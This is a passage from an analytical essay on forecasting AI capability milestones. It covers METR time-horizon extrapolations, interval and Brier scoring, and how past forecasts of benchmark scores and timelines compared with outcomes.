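The evidence on whether the paces match is mixed. METR found similar growth for visual computer use, but self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. Kwa and colleagues found that success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the messier and the tidier tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, though four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. The gap could plausibly widen because, as Newsroom America mentions, companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check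 the answer. But some gaps could close quickly. In one visual test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its developers examined, and better tools might fix many of those.

An analyst who can't choose one value for *G* can give it a distribution. If every value from 1 to 100 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the paces match, the average delay is 435 days. In the running example, transfer then accounts for 77% of the variance in the date, and METR's intervals for the horizon and the doubling time account for nearly all the rest. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' judgement that most of the uncertainty lies outside their plot.

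### The ranking for a one-month horizon

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon and a doubling time of 131 days, which give a date of September 2027. The growth-curve row uses the dates in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, where a month is probably about 720 hours. The noise row uses Opus 4.6. Some rows represent choices and others represent errors, and the ranges aren't equally probable, so rows with similar effects could easily swap ranks.

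The order also depends on how far away the target is. Only 2.6 doublings remain from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, so the same interval for the doubling time would spread the date over 142 days instead of 268. A constant transfer gap has the same effect however many doublings remain, so its relative importance grows as AI models approach the target.

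| Input | Range or alternative | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to visual computer use | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | 700 to 870 days later |
| Years in the fit | From 2019 or from 2024 | 532-day spread |
| Shared error in human times | Factor of 2.3 in either direction | 315-day spread |
| Success rate | 80% instead of 50% | 305 days later |
| Growth curve | Linear, power-law or quadratic trend in ability | About a 300-day spread |
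| Starting horizon | 170 to 729 minutes | 275-day spread |
| Doubling time, with the years fixed | 107 to 161 days | 268-day spread |
| Independent noise in human times | Corrected instead of uncorrected | 54 to 97 days later |
| Shape of the success curve | Reasonable alternatives to the logistic | Up to 81 days later |
| Task weights or shortest tasks | Equal weights, or shortest tasks left out | Less than 20 days |

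## How published intervals have compared with what happened

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected much slower AI progress than occurred. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have been more accurate, with some predicting too much progress and others too little, but METR's 2025 range for the one-month milestone looks likely to be too late.

### Scoring an interval

The simplest test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the actual outcome. About eight out of ten 80% intervals should do so, but with a sample this small, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have six or fewer about 12% of the time. Coverage also ignores width, so a forecaster could reach 80% with eight intervals a century wide and two a day wide.

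The interval score, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, penalises both width and misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *x* with probability 1 − *α*,

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - x,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x - u,\ 0)$$

A range's score is its width plus a penalty if the milestone falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the milestone to the nearer end of the range, multiplied by 5 for a 60% range, 10 for an 80% range and 40 for a 95% range. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% range of 12 months and another gives one of 36 months. If the milestone falls inside both, they score 12 and 36. If it comes four months before the narrow range starts but inside the wide one, they score 52 and 36.

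Because of the multiplier, forecasters do best by reporting the range they believe. Making the late end of an 80% range one month later adds one month to the score, but takes ten months off the penalty if the milestone comes later still. The change is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a later date is above 10%, so the late end should be where that chance is exactly 10%.

A range with no upper end gets an infinite score. The Brier score is better for such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of reaching the target by a given year and the result, which is 1 if the target was reached by then and 0 if it was not.

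When a forecast gives a range of dates, a miss on the early side also shows up sooner than a miss on the late side. METR's range for the one-month milestone ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If AI models reach the milestone before that range, the miss will be known by mid-2028, but a miss on the late side cannot be known before mid-2030. A count made today will therefore overstate how often milestones arrive earlier than forecast. Forecasts of a score on a fixed day avoid this problem because misses in either direction become known on that day.

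### Why several forecasts can be one test

Forecasts that extend the same trend tend to be wrong at the same time. If progress speeds up, AI models will beat the forecasts for coding, mathematics and hacking in the same year. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so earlier forecasts based on any of those measures could have underestimated progress for the same reason.

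If the hits and misses of *N* forecasts have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence on coverage as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count for fewer than two. Nobody knows the right correlation for AI forecasts, but forecasts of the same benchmark for the same day must be close to 1.

### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

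In August 2021 the forecasting company Hypermind collected predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned the predictions. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the general knowledge test.

Only two of the forecasters' four 90% ranges for June 2022 benchmark scores contained the actual score. On MATH, the central forecast was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the central forecast was 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. Both scores were above their ranges. The scores for video recognition and for resistance to deliberately misleading images were within their ranges, and the latter was below the central forecast.

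The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. By 2022, AI models had reached about 50%, a level forecasters had not expected until 2025. On the log-odds scale, where a logistic trend is a straight line, this improvement was almost four times as large as the central forecast for 2022 implied.

Google published Minerva, the AI model that scored 50.3%, at the end of June. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so a week's delay would have turned the largest underestimate in the contest into an overestimate. Records on a single benchmark move in jumps, so a smooth distribution around a trend underestimates how far the score can be from the trend on a given day.

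The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on various risks. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to progress being as fast as it turned out to be.

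| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030.

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would turn out as they did. But a single cause, faster progress in language models, could produce all four results, and then the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave to any of the four. The forecasts still missed badly, but this counts as one miss rather than four, and it overlaps with the Hypermind result because both groups forecast MATH and MMLU.

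Most of these forecasters used judgement rather than a fitted line. Their record shows how much the progress surprised informed people at the time, but it does not test methods for extrapolating a trend.

### A fitted forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a forecast that does test such a method. To predict benchmark scores, they first fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings on Chatbot Arena against their release dates. Chatbot Arena is a website where users choose the better of two AI models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. This second step can use every AI model with a rating and a score, not just the few at the frontier.

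Pimpale and colleagues ran a hindcast in which they predicted the performance of several groups of AI models, each from models released earlier. For frontier models, the two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Replacing the ratings with a combined score from other benchmarks lowered the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but they used the ratings because almost every public frontier model had one.

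For January 2026, they forecast SWE-bench Verified scores of about 55% for AI models in a simple agent with three tools and no special tuning, and about 85% (87% in the detailed results) for the best tuned agents. The best agents reached about 81% by December 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists only 76.8% for November, but it covers selected AI models. In that paper's data, the odds of solving a task grew 5.8-fold a year. At that pace, the difference between 81% and 87% is about three months of progress, so the forecast slightly overestimated how fast the best agents would improve. The forecast for the simple agent is harder to check because leaderboards mostly report tuned agents.

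On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, the forecast was instead too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to solve 66%, and the best result at the end of 2025 was 82%. The 16-point error amounts to more than six problems and is well above the typical error in the hindcast. The researchers had warned that progress could be faster than forecast, because nearly all their data came from before companies trained AI models to reason at length.

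The same study also gave dates, with 95% intervals from a bootstrap.

| Milestone | Central date | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 23 months |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 36 months |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 93 months |

The SWE-bench Verified interval contained the outcome. Kaliaperumal records 85.1% in April 2026 and between 93% and 97% for four AI models in July, so an AI model passed 90% by July, within about four months of the central date. The interval's score is 23 months, the lowest possible for a range that wide.

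The RE-Bench interval will almost certainly contain its outcome, but its score cannot be better than 93 months. A two-year interval that missed by 1.7 months would score slightly better, even with the heavy penalty for missing a 95% interval. All three intervals extend further on the late side, as expected for a ratio with an uncertain slope.

### Surveys of forecasters for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey of 413 people at the end of 2024 with the actual results. Respondents predicted the best scores that would be reached on several benchmarks by 31 December 2025.

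| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | not listed here | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified were also close. Overall, the forecasts were much more accurate than in 2021 and 2022. The only large miss was again on Cybench, where progress was faster than forecast. The comparison uses only medians, so it doesn't test whether the forecasters' ranges were the right width.

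The FrontierMath result benefited from news that came out while the survey was open. OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and 275 of the 413 entrants answered after the announcement. To be accurate, they had to predict less than a doubling, whereas earlier entrants had to predict a 20-fold rise.

A median forecast can also look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the combined forecast. But Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth overall, expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and two colleagues expected too much on RE-Bench. Forecasters who expect fast progress on every benchmark will score well or badly depending on which benchmarks the survey includes.

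A forecast's measured error also depends on how the result is decided. The survey counted only one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified problem, so, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains, it excluded a 71.7% score for o3 that allowed five attempts. The best eligible score at the time was 62%. On OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from about 6 to 12.6 points.

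The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January 2026. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so they can't be checked yet.

### When AI would match superforecasters

ForecastBench tests how well AI models predict real events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 would close in a little over a year. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

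A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 and projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It also fitted separate trends to the two kinds of question on the benchmark, which reached parity in June and August 2026, both earlier than the trend for all questions. The overall score averages the two kinds, so it should not reach parity after both of them have. This inconsistency suggests that, roughly, the choice of fit can move the date by at least three months.

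By mid-July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That is about four months before the projected date and well inside both intervals. The two forecasts concern the same event and share most of their data, so they count as one success.

How firm a success it is depends on what counts as parity. *The copier line* gives the institute's *p*-values for the hypothesis that each leading system is exactly as accurate as superforecasters. They are 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but also with a small remaining gap, so they do not show when the gap closed.

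Repeated testing makes an early date more likely. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company Good Judgment reports its forecasters' objection that several systems are tested every two weeks and one will eventually pass by chance. If ten systems were each truly worse than superforecasters by one standard error, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would appear better would be 82%. The real figure is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, but the bias is in the same direction as for record-setting AI models in a time-horizon trend.

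The type of system had also changed, from a single AI model, GPT-4.5, to Cassi, which searches for information, breaks each question into parts and combines forecasts from several models. *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters still beat the AI systems in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. The interval was correct for the benchmark it described, but a reader who took it as a date for AI matching the best human forecasters in general would have less reason to call it correct.

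### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

Some observers expected AI progress in 2025 to be much faster than it was. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, shorter by a factor of 3.5.

Extending METR's old trend at a steady rate gave better predictions, though progress was faster than it predicted. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached its time horizon one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time predicted. That puts their horizons 10% to 35% above the trend line, which is less than the measurement error for a single model's horizon. Four early results seem more convincing than one, but they aren't independent because they share a task suite and a fitted line.

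Late in 2025, an informal poll asked METR staff how long the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, the 12 people who answered for 16 hours gave a 68% chance of exceeding it, and the 10 who answered for 32 hours gave a 29% chance. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. Some readers thought this was far above the trend, because the longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes.

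In January 2026 Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. She set the median above the long-run trend because recent growth might be faster.

By March, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result had convinced her that the forecast was far too low, though she did not trust the exact number. She noted that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and that ten months of progress were still to come. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

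The January range contains the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported on TH2 in November, and its median is only 0.17 doublings below that figure. Because the result fell inside the range, the score is the range's width, 1.4 doublings. If the result had been 100 hours, the score would have been 8.0.

The revised guess was therefore further from the reported figure than the original. It implied a doubling every 108 days, from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December, which is close to the 110 days or so that Kinniment and colleagues found. The error more likely came from the starting point, because Cotra updated strongly on a single noisy result near the limit of what the suite could measure. At that growth rate, 12 hours would have become 74 hours by 20 November. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 without public tasks and with METR's correction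 for noisy human times, gives 33 hours.

These forecasts can't be judged with confidence because the suite changed. The January range was too low after all if the same AI models would have measured more than 40 hours on TH1.1. A difference of only 48% between the suites would be enough for that, and GPT-5's horizon changed by 55% when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1. The March guess would be right only if the difference were nearly fourfold.

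The year also has a few weeks left. At the November pace, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to 32 by mid-December and about 35 by the end of the month. That would still be inside Cotra's January range, but it would change the result of the second question in the METR poll. If the horizon ends the year between 16 and 32 hours, the poll's two averages have a Brier score of 0.09, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. If it ends above 32 hours, their score is 0.30. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would publish a comparable figure, and it is debatable whether a result on a new suite is comparable.

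### METR's range for the one-month milestone

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used resampling to estimate that AI would reach a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The current trend points to a date before that range. Starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026, with a doubling every 110 days, AI models would reach the target in early September 2027, about 22 months before the central date and ten months before the early end. This is a projection, so the range could still prove correct, but the trend would have to slow considerably.

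| Assumption from November 2026 | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling time of 110 days, as reported on TH2 | September 2027 |
| 154 days, the average from Claude Opus 4.5 to the 27-hour result | end of December 2027 |
| 207 days, the 2019–2025 trend | May 2028 |
| 224 days | start of July 2028 |

Even if growth immediately fell back to the old trend, AI models would reach the target slightly before the range begins. To reach it within the range, they would have to improve more slowly than they did on average between 2019 and 2025.

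The change of task suite can move the projected date by months, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason the date falls outside the range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. But at 110 days per doubling, the milestone would fall in mid-2028 only if today's longest horizon on the original suite were about four hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 was already at 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite a year ago.

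If the milestone comes in early September 2027, the interval score will be about 123 months, of which 24 come from the width and the rest from the penalty for missing by ten months. A range twice as wide with the same centre, from mid-2027 to mid-2031, would have scored 48.

Kwa and colleagues had calculated a distribution fitted only to AI models from 2024 and 2025, and it contains the new date. That fit used seven AI models, so giving it little weight was reasonable at the time. The probable miss therefore comes more from choosing one fitting window for the published range than from the resampling.

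The worked example from January 2026 has so far held up better. It gave the same date as the November figures, early September 2027, but only because two errors cancelled out. The example implied a horizon longer than 27 hours for November and a pace slower than one doubling every 110 days, so an unchanged date does not show that the level and slope used to calculate it were right.

A prediction about the pace of growth has also been accurate so far. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling every 110 days, which is the pace reported in November.

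### Counting hits and misses

The table collects the forecasts above that came with a range and have either come due or have a clear projected outcome.

| Forecast | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four Hypermind scores for June 2022 | 90% each | Two inside, two above |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, by Pimpale and colleagues | 95% | Inside, slightly late |
| Parity on ForecastBench, by the Forecasting Research Institute (two forecasts) | 95% each | Both inside, early |
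| Longest horizon at the end of 2026, by Cotra | 60% | Inside so far |
| One-month horizon, by Kwa and colleagues | 80% | Probably earlier than the range |

If the last two turn out as expected, the total will be six hits out of nine, compared with the 7.9 implied by the stated probabilities. If the nine were independent and the ranges well calibrated, three or more misses would still happen about 8% of the time. The nine are far from independent, which makes coverage this low even less surprising. People may also remember and discuss misses more than hits, which would make any list of well-known forecasts look worse than the full record.

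In all three misses, progress was faster than the interval allowed, and this shared direction is more informative than the number of misses. Forecasts of dates can show this pattern because early misses are observed before late ones, but that does not explain the MATH and MMLU misses, because those forecasts were for scores on a fixed day. Other forecasts, such as the forecast of the January 2026 SWE-bench Verified score, predicted faster progress than occurred, which is a reason not to move every date earlier by a standard amount.

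### A date that moved by a year in three months

Forecasts that have not come due can still be informative if the forecaster revises them. For any coherent forecast,

$$\text{Var}(\text{date}) = E[\text{Var}(\text{date} \mid \text{news})] + \text{Var}(E[\text{date} \mid \text{news}])$$

The variance of today's forecast equals the variance expected to remain after the next piece of news plus the variance of the shift that the news will cause. Both terms are positive, so revisions should not typically be larger than the stated uncertainty. An 80% range of two years corresponds to a standard deviation of about nine months, so a forecaster who publishes that range should be surprised to move the central date by two years.

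The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often enough to suggest how large the uncertainty really is. In 2025, Lifland pushed back his median date for a superhuman coder by 27 months after critics found errors in the group's statistical model. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought forward their dates for a related milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. They all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, so even his forecast moved by about a year or more.

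Most of the revision came from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration into a range of 1.2 to 2.4. A factor of 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the group's statistical model than 1.7 was.

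The supporting calculations give dates within about a year and a half of one another. This agreement counts for less because at least two of the methods rely on evidence about Anthropic. One uses METR's estimate for the company, and another extends the company's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated.

In August 2025, a commenter on tdko's thread pointed out that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the best score was 75%. In the scores that Kaliaperumal collected, the first AI model to reach 85% came out in April 2026, about eight months late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that the speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, while its revenue of $20 billion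 a year was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. A reader scoring the unchanged scenario on this measure would have called it too fast one year and too slow the next. The two revisions of the group's dates suggest allowing for movements of one to two years when choosing the width of a range. This is only a rough guide, because the revisions concern different milestones, one revision corrected mistakes, and large revisions attract more notice than small ones.
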